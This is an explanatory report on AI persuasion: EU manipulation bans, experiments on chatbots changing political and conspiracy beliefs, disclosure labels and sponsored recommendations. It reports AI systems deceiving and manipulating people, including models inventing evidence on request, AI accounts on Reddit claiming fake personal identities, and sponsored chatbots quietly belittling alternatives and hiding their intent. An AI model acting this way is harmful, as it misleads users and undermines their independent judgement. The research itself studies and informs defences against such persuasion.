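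Under Recital 29, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising that complies with the law, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The ban also should not affect lawful medical practice, such as psychological treatment with the patient's explicit consent.

False statements are not always deceptive techniques. Language models sometimes "hallucinate", producing false information without their developers intending it. The Commission says this may not count as deception, given the limits of current technology, especially if the provider has told users about the problem and built in safeguards to reduce it. The argument is weaker for systems meant for sensitive contexts such as health, education or elections, where false information is likely to do serious harm.

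A persuasive chatbot that hallucinates a statistic may be exempt from the ban, but one that has learned to invent statistics because they win arguments looks much more like the Commission's example of a system that learns to deceive to improve its performance. Both chatbots might produce the same false statistic, so an authority would have to examine how the company trained the model, or test whether its errors consistently favour the side it is arguing for.

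Finally, a manipulative, deceptive or even subliminal system can fall outside Article 5 because it isn't likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission says that authorities should interpret all the Article 5 bans narrowly, because they carry the highest fines and interfere most with the freedoms of others. But the Commission defines the three techniques broadly, so the narrowness would have to come mainly from the requirements of material distortion and significant harm.

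### Exploiting vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Recital 29 gives people living in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities as examples of the last category, which the 2021 proposal did not include. As in Article 5(1)(a), the system must have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour, and significant harm must result or be reasonably likely. But the system need not use a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, because exploiting the vulnerability replaces that condition. Vestager's talking toy would be a natural example. An adult who is lonely or bad at arguing would qualify only if the weakness came from one of the listed causes.

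### Dates, fines and enforcement

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The Commission approved its draft guidelines two days later. Under the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025), the guidelines would become applicable only once it had formally adopted them in every official language. The translations have been available since 29 July 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

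A provider or deployer that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or, if it is a company, up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for EU institutions is €1.5 million, and each member state decides whether its own public authorities can be fined. The European Commission notes that one act may break several rules, such as an unlabelled deepfake that is also a deceptive technique. Authorities must then respect the principle that nobody should be punished twice for the same offence.

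National market surveillance authorities enforce the bans, as they do the rules on unsafe products. They can open cases on their own initiative, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. If a case crosses borders, the authority must inform the Commission and the other countries. The Commission can then decide whether the system is prohibited, so that all member states treat it the same way.

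These enforcement rules started to apply on 2 August 2026, eighteen months after the bans. In May 2026, the European Commission reported that member states were still designating their authorities and that nobody yet had practical experience with the bans. Most of the governments that took part in its consultation saw no need to amend the list of bans, largely because they had no cases to judge it by.

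The Commission also looked for evidence in the OECD's database of AI incidents, examining 3,791 reported between January 2024 and May 2025. About 30% deserved closer analysis, and roughly two thirds of those either fell under Article 5 or were similar enough that the Commission considered whether Article 5 should cover them. That is about a fifth of all the incidents, but it includes every prohibited practice, not only manipulation. Most of the database comes from media coverage, many of the incidents happened outside Europe, and the summaries were often too short to classify with confidence.

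The review gives some indication of how the Commission would approach persuasive chatbots. According to the review, the most harmful self-help and therapy chatbots potentially fall under Article 5(1)(a) or (b), and AI companions that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in a harmful way may too. Similarly, the ban may cover addictive design and "dark patterns", interfaces that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. It may also cover some systems used in political disinformation campaigns, if they meet all the conditions.

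The Commission did not add the bans that respondents had requested on voice clones in consumer apps and on AI-generated personas for political messaging. It judged that these did not appear to meet the threshold for prohibition, given the current state of AI and the incidents on record. The decision concerns these practices as general categories, so a particular persona that deceived people into significant harm could still break the existing ban.

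The Commission must review Article 5's list of banned practices every year, but it can't change the list by itself. Any addition needs a legislative amendment, like the one that banned nudification apps.

### Similar bans outside the EU

Legislators in some other countries have adopted similar language. Brazil's main AI bill, as introduced in the Senate in 2023, would have banned systems that use subliminal techniques to induce people to behave in ways that endanger their health or safety. Like the EU's final text, it covered both the aim and the effect of a system. The Senate passed an amended version in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house. Kazakhstan's AI law, signed in November 2025, also bans systems that distort people's behaviour by subliminal or manipulative methods. Both texts follow the EU's in addressing the effect on a person's behaviour, whereas the older broadcasting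 bans concerned only the hidden message.

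## How language models change opinions: the volume of factual claims

The bans cover only some persuasive techniques, so it matters which ones make chatbots persuasive. The largest test so far is three experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. The chatbots changed people's minds most when they packed the conversation with factual claims.

### The *Science* experiments

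Between December 2024 and May 2025, the team had 42,357 British adults discuss politics online with one of 19 language models. Some took part more than once, giving 76,977 responses in total. The models argued for 707 different positions on political issues. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes. The average persuasion effect was 9.4 points.

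The team varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the participant. The table lists the persuasion effect without each change and how many points the change added.

| Change | Added points | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4.5 | 3.6 | 6.9 |
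| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4o | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Reward model choosing the replies, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Reward model choosing the replies, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in OpenAI's post-training. The newer version was more persuasive by more than the 3.2 points the team predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power. At 11.8 points, it also beat two much larger models, GPT-4.5 (10.5) and xAI's Grok-3 (9.1). When the team gave a range of open models identical post-training, persuasion rose by 1.8 points for every tenfold increase in size. Among the commercial models, the gain was 0.3 points and could have been due to chance.

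Post-training models to imitate successful conversations did not make them more persuasive. Letting a reward model choose their replies worked much better, at least for open models. Hackenburg and colleagues report that it raised the persuasive effect of a small version of Meta's Llama from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A model of that size can run on a laptop, so a campaigner would not need a commercial model or have to get around its safeguards. Commercial models gained less, perhaps because their drafts are so similar that choosing among them makes little difference.

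Much of the public worry about AI persuasion concerns personalisation, but earlier experiments gave mixed results on whether it makes messages more persuasive. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found that political advertisements worked better when they matched the reader's personality. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no significant advantage for messages that GPT-4 tailored to each reader. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

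The *Science* experiments were large enough to detect a small benefit from personalisation. The team gave some models the participant's starting opinion and reasons, and others also age, party, ideology and similar details. No method of personalisation added more than a point. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message, which contradicts Argyle and colleagues on the effect of interaction.

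### More claims, fewer of them accurate

Of the eight strategies, telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling the model only to be as persuasive as possible. The next-best strategy beat that bare instruction by 1.4 points. Two strategies that psychologists have tested with human persuaders did worse than the bare instruction: recasting the issue in terms of the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views at length before arguing. These may work better when a person uses them, because people may find a machine's empathy less convincing.

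Strategies that produced more claims also persuaded more, with a correlation of 0.77. The plausible range was wide, from 0.09 to 0.99, because each experiment had only eight strategies. Each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. Information density accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasion across all conditions in the study, and 75% among commercial models.

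To estimate the maximum combined effect of these methods, the team selected the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive. These conversations shifted opinions by an average of 15.9 points, and by 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. The language models made an average of 22.5 claims per conversation, four times the usual 5.6, and 30% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% overall.

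The team had checked all 466,769 claims by asking a version of GPT-4o with web access to score each from 0 to 100. On a sample, its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50, which the team counted as accurate. Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also lowered that share:

- Instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts cut it from 78% to 62%.
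- The same instruction cut GPT-4.5's share from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.
- OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o cut it by 12.5 points.
- Choosing replies with the reward model cut it by 2.2 points.

Imitation training did the opposite, adding 4.9 points of accuracy and no persuasion.

David Rand, one of the senior researchers, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) that lies are not more compelling than truth. A model told to keep producing facts may run short of good ones. The team also told one version of Llama to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In a broader analysis, conditions with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the team accounted for the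 total number of claims.

### AI against expert persuaders

None of these findings shows whether a chatbot persuades better than a skilled person. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled experiments comparing chatbots with people and found almost no average difference (0.02 standard deviations), although the results varied widely. Few studies had tested chatbots against experts who had money at stake. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) did this in three experiments on attitudes, run between October 2025 and May 2026 with models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

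Participants did not know whether their partner was a person or a machine. All the AI systems were told to supply information, the instruction that had worked best in the *Science* experiments. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. Most groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters voted on which ten policy positions everyone would argue.

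| Human persuaders | Preparation | Persuasion effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

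The team estimated an effect for each of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments, and even the best fell 4 points short of the AI average. Among people who had opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

The coaching tool let debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. It also showed them how far each of their past conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have said at any point. After this coaching, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more claims per conversation, but their persuasion effect rose by only one point, which could have been chance. The table's figure for the AI's lead over coached debaters comes from the second experiment alone. The comparable lead before coaching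 is 6.0 points, rather than the 4.6 from pooling all three experiments, so the gap narrowed by about a third.

### Slowing the AI down

The second experiment also included an AI system with a handicap. The team instructed it to write about as many words as a debater (it averaged 55 per message) and made it wait about 92 seconds before each reply.

With the handicap, the AI only tied with the coached debaters. The difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7, whereas the unconstrained AI had led by 4.1. People had just as many exchanges with the slowed AI, so shorter conversations don't explain why it lost its lead. But it made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

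The team plotted the average number of claims against the average persuasion effect for 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The points fell close to a single line, which accounted for 89% of the variation between groups (R² = 0.89). The number of claims is on a logarithmic scale, so going from 5 claims to 10 corresponds to the same gain in persuasion as going from 20 to 40. After accounting for the number of claims, the team found no clear difference between humans and machines.

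The R² of 0.89 describes 13 averages, and averaging removes most of the differences between individuals, so it does not mean that the number of claims explains 89% of the variation in how much individuals changed their minds. Groups with similar effects could also make very different numbers of claims. The coached debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies that they went from roughly three to between four and five. The slowed AI made 12 and was no more persuasive. The debaters may have argued better with each claim, or people may have been readier to believe them.

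### Voters in three countries

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same approach works on support for a candidate. The experiments took place around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. Each participant talked to an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The models moved people towards the candidate they liked less, and by more than researchers usually find with video advertisements. The team also tested persuasion on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics.

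Much of the persuasive effect in this study also depended on facts. *AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) reports that the effect fell by more than half when the team stopped the models from using factual claims. The team also examined 27 persuasive strategies, and *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary that accompanied the study, reports that the use of facts was among the strongest predictors of success.

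The models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-leaning candidates, Scientific American reported, although they were instructed to stay truthful. Vargiu and Nai worry that persuasive AI could spread errors unevenly across the political spectrum in this way. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, and had agreed to take part, so the results may not carry over to a real campaign.

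### Promoting and debunking conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories allow a clearer test than most policy questions, because the evidence usually favours one side, whereas both sides of most policy debates can cite real evidence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued either for or against it. The researchers compared participants' beliefs before and after the conversation. They did not use a control group, because people in similar experiments who talked about something else barely changed their minds.

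The first chatbot was a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. It raised belief in the theories by 13.6 points when it promoted them and lowered it by a similar amount, 12.1 points, when it debunked them. The ordinary version of GPT-4o changed belief by almost the same amounts in both directions, so its safeguards made little difference. People also rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger and more informative when it was promoting a theory. But debunking moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, while promotion moved only 7% that far.

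The team then told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This barely affected debunking, which still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but promotion now raised belief by only 4.6 points, down from 11.9. Part of the fall came from the roughly 15% of promotion conversations in which the model declined to argue for the theory and often argued against it. Even when it complied, promotion had only 64% of its earlier effect.

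A final experiment gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theories, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Developers can evidently build a model that won't follow such an instruction, but the other three followed it readily.

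Another experiment removed facts, rather than falsehoods, from a chatbot's arguments. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested a debunking chatbot on people who believed a conspiracy theory, removing one of its features at a time. The standard chatbot lowered belief by 10.9 points. It did about as well when its goal was to inform rather than persuade, or when the researchers presented the conversation as a debate. Without evidence or reasoning, it used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, and lowered belief by only 3.8 points.

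### Does asking for more information always help?

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, took the information prompt from the *Science* experiments and gave it to seven newer models. In two experiments with 19,145 people, the models argued about the minimum wage and about college tuition for illegal immigrants. They persuaded better than campaign advertisements. On tuition, for example, they raised the share of people in favour by 20 points and a video by 13.5. (These are percentages of people who support a policy, so they don't compare directly with the shifts on a 100-point scale elsewhere.)

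The information prompt made Claude and Grok more persuasive but made GPT much less so. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1's effect fell from 17.1 points to 12.7, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 gained less than a point each. Averaged over the four models in that experiment, the prompt made no clear difference. This is evidence against treating the *Science* result as a general rule, especially since GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were among the models that gained most from the prompt in that study.

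Newer models may already offer so many facts that asking for more adds little. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr counted about two claims per message from their chatbot, almost three times the rate in the *Science* experiments, and they think the newer model is the most likely reason. The higher rate would explain why asking for more facts stopped helping, but not why it made GPT less persuasive. A model told to be informative can become dull or make its best argument hard to notice.

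### Is it the number of claims?

None of these experiments randomised the number of claims on its own. The *Science* team assigned strategies at random, so the strategies did cause the differences in persuasion, but an instruction to use evidence affects more than the number of claims. It also affects which arguments a model picks, how confident it sounds and how much it says about the listener's feelings. Slowing the AI changed several things at once too. It removed two thirds of the claims, shortened each message by about four fifths and added a minute and a half of waiting, and participants found the slowed AI more human.

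There is some evidence that information mattered more than the other changes. When the AI slowed down, people's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell by almost 12 points each. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by just over half as much. The number of claims also correlated more closely with persuasion than the number of words did.

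In the *Science* experiments, the reward model made open models 2.3 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims account for about a seventh of the gain. The rest must come from something else, such as better claims or a better way of presenting them.

*Just the Facts* comes closest to directly testing whether the number of claims affects persuasion. The researchers told one chatbot to be as brief as it could while still persuading. It wrote half as many words as the standard chatbot and made a third fewer claims (17.7 instead of 26.2), but it reduced belief by 13.8 points, slightly more than the standard chatbot did. If each claim added 0.3 points, the brief chatbot should have been about 2.6 points less persuasive. The researchers' estimate makes a loss of more than 1.5 points unlikely.

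Volume could still matter, because later claims may add less than earlier ones. If the effect of each added claim shrinks as steeply as the slowed-AI experiment suggests, the brief chatbot should have lost only about 1.5 points, which is at the edge of what the result allows. The comparison is rough, since the studies counted claims differently and one measured belief in conspiracy theories while the others measured opinions on policy. Costello and colleagues suggest that persuasion may depend on finding the right counterevidence rather than on the volume of facts.

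Four explanations could account for why more claims go with more persuasion:

- **Added reasons.** Each claim may be one more reason to change one's mind. This fits the sharp losses when researchers remove facts altogether, but not the brief chatbot's success, unless the returns diminish quickly.
- **A better chance of a hit.** People may each have an argument that would move them, and a persuader who makes 37 claims is more likely to land on it than one who makes five. This could explain why a short but well-aimed reply does well. In *Just the Facts*, participants told the AI why they believed the theory, and a single message written in response kept about 79% of the full conversation's effect. On the other hand, if people differed greatly in what moves them, personalisation should have been worth more than 0.4 points. It's possible that a person's age, party and starting opinion are poor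 guides to which argument will work.
- **Number as a cue.** Psychologists have long known that people who aren't thinking hard can take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case. On this account, weak claims should work nearly as well as good ones.
- **Less time to object.** An instant reply with half a dozen claims in it may leave people no time to think of objections to each. But the readers weren't rushed by a clock. The chat closed only after four minutes without a reply, which is long enough to read a reply of 294 words and think about it, though not to look everything up.

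If people were treating the number of claims as a cue or had no time to object, their new opinions should fade faster than usual, because opinions formed without much thought tend not to last. The follow-up to the 2026 experiments did not find faster fading. An experiment that varied only the number of claims, keeping the length and speed of the replies fixed, would better distinguish the four explanations.

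### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of them rated the same issues. About ten months had passed for most of them and about five for the rest. The AI's effect on these people had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About 14% of the AI's effect remained, and 5% of the humans'.

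Studies with shorter follow-ups found that more of the effect lasted. In the *Science* experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Petrova reports that about a third of the effect on voters persisted weeks later. The effects of debunking conspiracy theories seem to last longest. Costello and colleagues write that in the original 2024 experiments, the effect had hardly changed after two months. One possible reason is that people rarely hear anyone argue about their favourite conspiracy theory again, whereas news and conversation keep pulling political opinions back towards where they were.

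### True claims, false claims and ordinary argument

A conversation full of facts looks like rational persuasion, and the results partly support this. Chatbots are much less persuasive when they can't offer evidence, which one would not expect if they worked by charm or emotional pressure. Human persuaders who made more claims also tended to do better, so the chatbots seem to do what good human arguers do, only more of it.

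People seldom seem to notice when a claim is false. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion and with people's feeling that they had learned a lot. People's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost uncorrelated with the number of inaccurate claims (a correlation of 0.05). An AI system that makes 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation makes one about every 23 seconds, and anyone who wanted to check them all would have to stop talking to do it.

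People can't verify most of what a language model tells them, which weakens the claim that they are free to inspect its reasons. They can't verify most of what a debater or canvasser tells them either, and some of the AI models in the 2026 study were more accurate on average than the human persuaders. People's new beliefs can also change again. When Costello and colleagues told participants that the chatbot had misled them and had another chatbot rebut its false claims, belief in the conspiracy theory fell below its starting level.

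The listener's judgement filters out so little that the persuader's honesty largely determines how far this is ordinary argument. The truthfulness instruction shows that honesty can make a large difference when the conclusion is false. But even under that instruction, GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories a little by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out the context that would explain them. When it promoted the theories without the instruction, the quarter of its conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 11.5 points, almost the same as the average for all of them.

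## What hiding the speaker, the purpose or the sponsor changes

Many people in the conversation experiments did not know what instructions the chatbot was following. Researchers measure the effect of hiding the speaker, the purpose or the sponsor by revealing it to only some participants. In political experiments, revealing the speaker has barely changed how persuasive the messages were, while revealing the purpose has cut their effect roughly in half. In a shopping experiment, revealing the sponsor made little difference.

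### The speaker

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required providers to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested such a disclosure in the week before the duty took effect. Participants each discussed one of 60 British policy issues with a version of GPT-5.6. One group saw a card with the EU's official "AI generated" badge for at least ten seconds before the conversation, then banners above and below the messages throughout. Support for the policy rose by 13.1 points in this group and by 12.6 points among people who saw no label. The experiment was large enough to rule out a label effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. The label also made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they found it.

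Of the participants who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it afterwards, but it gave them no new information. In every group, including the one without a label, 98% or 99% of participants said they had been talking to an AI chatbot, probably because the replies were polished and full of facts. Almost 30% of the unlabelled group remembered a label that had not been there.

This leaves open what happens when people don't already know. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite two studies on this question. Gallegos and colleagues found that labelling written messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Boissin and colleagues found that a chatbot persuades about equally well whether people believe they are talking to a machine or a person.

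A persuader might even gain by admitting to being a machine. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, people who thought that an AI had written the other side's arguments were more receptive to them and more willing to share them and look for more. They also felt less animosity towards the people on that side. Being more open to an argument doesn't mean changing one's opinion, but these results give a campaign little reason to pass its chatbot off as a person.

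The evidence is less clear for social media, where readers assume that a comment comes from a person. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that their results don't show whether labels are useful there.

### The discontinued experiment on Reddit

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue them out of it, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies there from accounts that looked like those of ordinary users. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that the system drafted sixteen replies to each post, used a language model to judge them against one another in a tournament, and posted the winner after a random delay. To personalise some replies, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political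 views from earlier posts.

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the users on 26 April. Users had not agreed to take part in an experiment or to have a machine profile them, and the accounts had used invented identities. At least some of the AI systems had instructions to disregard the ethical implications of what they wrote. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, the researchers' draft paper was taken offline, and the principal investigator received a formal warning.

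Gülen (2025) reported in a press article, *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI's quiet power to persuade*, that the AI-written comments had changed minds more often than those by humans. Even if this is correct, it is weak evidence about secrecy, because no group of users saw the same comments labelled as AI-written. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the effect came from hiding that an AI wrote them.

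The comments themselves survive, because Reddit allowed the moderators to publish an archive of them. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed the 1,532 comments in it, which came from 33 accounts, and counted how often each tactic appeared:

| Tactic | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreeing with or correcting the other person | 93.3% |
| Citing an outside source, such as a law or a research report | 74.8% |
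| Conceding a point or partly agreeing | 72.6% |
| Claiming authority from personal experience | 64.7% |
| Referring to the other person's or a group's identity | 46.1% |
| Claiming a social, professional or personal identity | 42.9% |
| Claiming formal credentials | 3.9% |

Many comments also encouraged readers to judge by vivid or typical-looking cases instead of by how common something is. Compared with human forum members' counter-arguments, the AI comments claimed authority more often, were more adversarial, and relied more on outside sources than on experience.

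The speaker's identity adds little to an argument in a chat window, but on the forum it was often part of the evidence. In one comment arguing against a kind of intellectual aristocracy, the writer claimed to work in tech and to have met construction workers who explained social issues better than most political analysts. A language model has no job and has met no construction workers, but readers couldn't check these claims as they could check a statistic. Labeling the comment as AI-written would have removed its main support, whereas a research report cited in a labeled comment would still have supported the argument.

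Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that disclosure rules alone can't solve the problem, and that auditors should examine how AI systems build credibility. They analysed what the comments contained, not which tactics worked. The archive also doesn't show which model wrote each comment or which comments were personalised.

### The purpose

The third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study saw the intent disclosure. Besides the badge, their card gave the chatbot's instructions, partly quoted word for word, and the banner during the chat repeated that the chatbot was trying to change their opinion.

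Support for the policy rose by 6.3 points in this group, which was 6.8 points less than in the group that saw only the label, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points on that difference. The estimated effect was in the same direction on all 60 issues, and the researchers found no evidence that it depended on people's initial views of the policy.

People who saw the full card argued back more in their heads, found the conversation more manipulative and felt cooler towards the chatbot, but they were no angrier. This fits what psychologists call persuasion knowledge, the idea that people who recognise an attempt to persuade them evaluate the persuader's motives as well as the argument. But the researchers measured these reactions after people had given their final opinions, so the experiment can't prove that arguing back caused the smaller shift. People who saw the full card kept engaging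 with the chat, writing slightly more messages than those who saw nothing (3.4 against 3.0).

About half the effect remained even though participants had read a notice describing what the chatbot was trying to do and how. Some may have learned facts from it that they thought worth keeping. They also had to exchange two rounds of messages before they could leave, whereas people who see such a notice in real life could close the window.

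The card revealed everything at once, so much of the reduction may have come from revealing the order to hide the purpose, which is itself a reason for suspicion. A campaign that had to publish its instructions would have no reason to include such an order, so a real disclosure might have less effect than this one. The researchers also tested only one model with one prompt, on issues where chatbots had been unusually persuasive before. They warn that people may get used to disclosures and pay less attention to them. They also want disclosures to be binding and open to audit, because whoever writes one could be dishonest.

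People who had seen the card also considered the methods of the campaign behind the chatbot less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it. Both shifts were about a third of a point on seven-point scales. The identity label had no such effect. Few campaigns are likely to reveal their purpose voluntarily, since they stand to lose both persuasive power and goodwill by doing so.

### A warning that says nothing about the conversation

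A warning may not need to be so specific. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave Americans a short general text before they talked to a chatbot about politics. It explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present information selectively. It did not mention whether the chatbot in the study would do any of this.

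In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of fifteen political questions with Grok 4.5. Some saw the general warning, and others also saw a specific one that revealed which side the chatbot had been told to take. In both experiments the chatbot argued against the participant's opinion, unless that opinion was near the middle, in which case its side was chosen at random.

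Across both experiments, the warnings reduced opinion change by 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%. Without a warning, opinions moved by an average of 8.4 points. This is a raw before-and-after change, but the comparison between people with and without a warning is sound.

In the second experiment, the specific warning reduced the shift by 3.5 points, hardly more than the 3.2 points for the general one. Each estimate has a margin of error of more than three points, so the specific warning might still be noticeably better or worse. Taken at face value, the result suggests that people can defend themselves once they remember that a chatbot may have an agenda, perhaps without knowing what it is. The result also makes it less likely that the order to hide the goal explains all of the reduction in the British study, since the general warning did not mention any such order.

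Warnings could do harm if they made people distrust chatbots that give honest advice. Orchinik and Rand found that general trust in generative AI fell by less than one point out of 100, which could be due to chance. They did not test whether the warning also weakens accurate and helpful persuasion, such as a chatbot encouraging someone to get a vaccine.

When Costello and colleagues explicitly told people that a chatbot debunking conspiracy theories would try to persuade them, it still lowered their belief by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 for the standard chatbot. The data favoured no difference over a difference by about six to one, but they were also compatible with the announcement weakening the effect by as much as six points. The voters in Lin and colleagues' study also knew of the attempt to persuade them and still changed their minds.

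Openness may reduce a debunking chatbot's persuasiveness so little because the other side has few good arguments. Listeners who know that a speaker is arguing for one side will suspect that the other side has good arguments too. On housing or taxes they are right, but people who look for good arguments that the moon landings were faked will find few. Orchinik and Rand raise a similar possibility, noting that their political questions typically have reasonable arguments on both sides and that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs. This explanation remains a conjecture, because none of these experiments varied how one-sided the evidence was while keeping the warning the same.

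### The sponsor

According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google put advertisements into its AI-written search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in January 2026. OpenAI's pilot reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks. The same paper describes an earlier test in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative when their instructions gently nudged them towards it.

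*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, has the most detailed evidence on whether people follow such recommendations. The team recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and had each choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. A computer secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others. A person who ignored the promotion would therefore pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

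Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others talked to one of five chatbots, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which displayed books in a row with the sponsored one first. In one chatbot group, the chatbot described all the books neutrally. In the other three, it had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored ones. After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The team gave a score of zero to people who noticed no bias.

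| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that persuades, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that persuades and hides that it is doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

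Switching from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself. Instructing the chatbot to persuade made a large difference, and the effect was about the same for all five models. The chatbots persuaded mostly by making the other books sound worse rather than by praising the sponsored one. They added caveats to books without a sponsor, described them briefly and blandly, and wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the alternatives. Caveats and bland descriptions were the tactics most closely associated with customers choosing a sponsored book, followed by tailoring the pitch to the customer. The chatbots rarely made things up.

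This differs from the political experiments, where persuasion tended to rise with the number of checkable claims. The bookselling chatbots used slightly less analytical language for sponsored books than for others. A customer could read a whole pitch and find nothing false, because the influence came largely from what the chatbot left out about the alternatives.

### Why concealment weakened the pitch

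None of the customers in the 61.2% group knew about the sponsorship either, but in the last row the chatbot also had instructions to hide its attempts to persuade. It did so by treating sponsored and other books more alike. The gap between the two in how often it tailored its pitch to the customer shrank from 65 percentage points to 33. The gap in flat descriptions shrank from 42 points to 8, and the extra length from 67 words to 29. Those habits had helped sell books and had presumably also made attentive customers suspicious.

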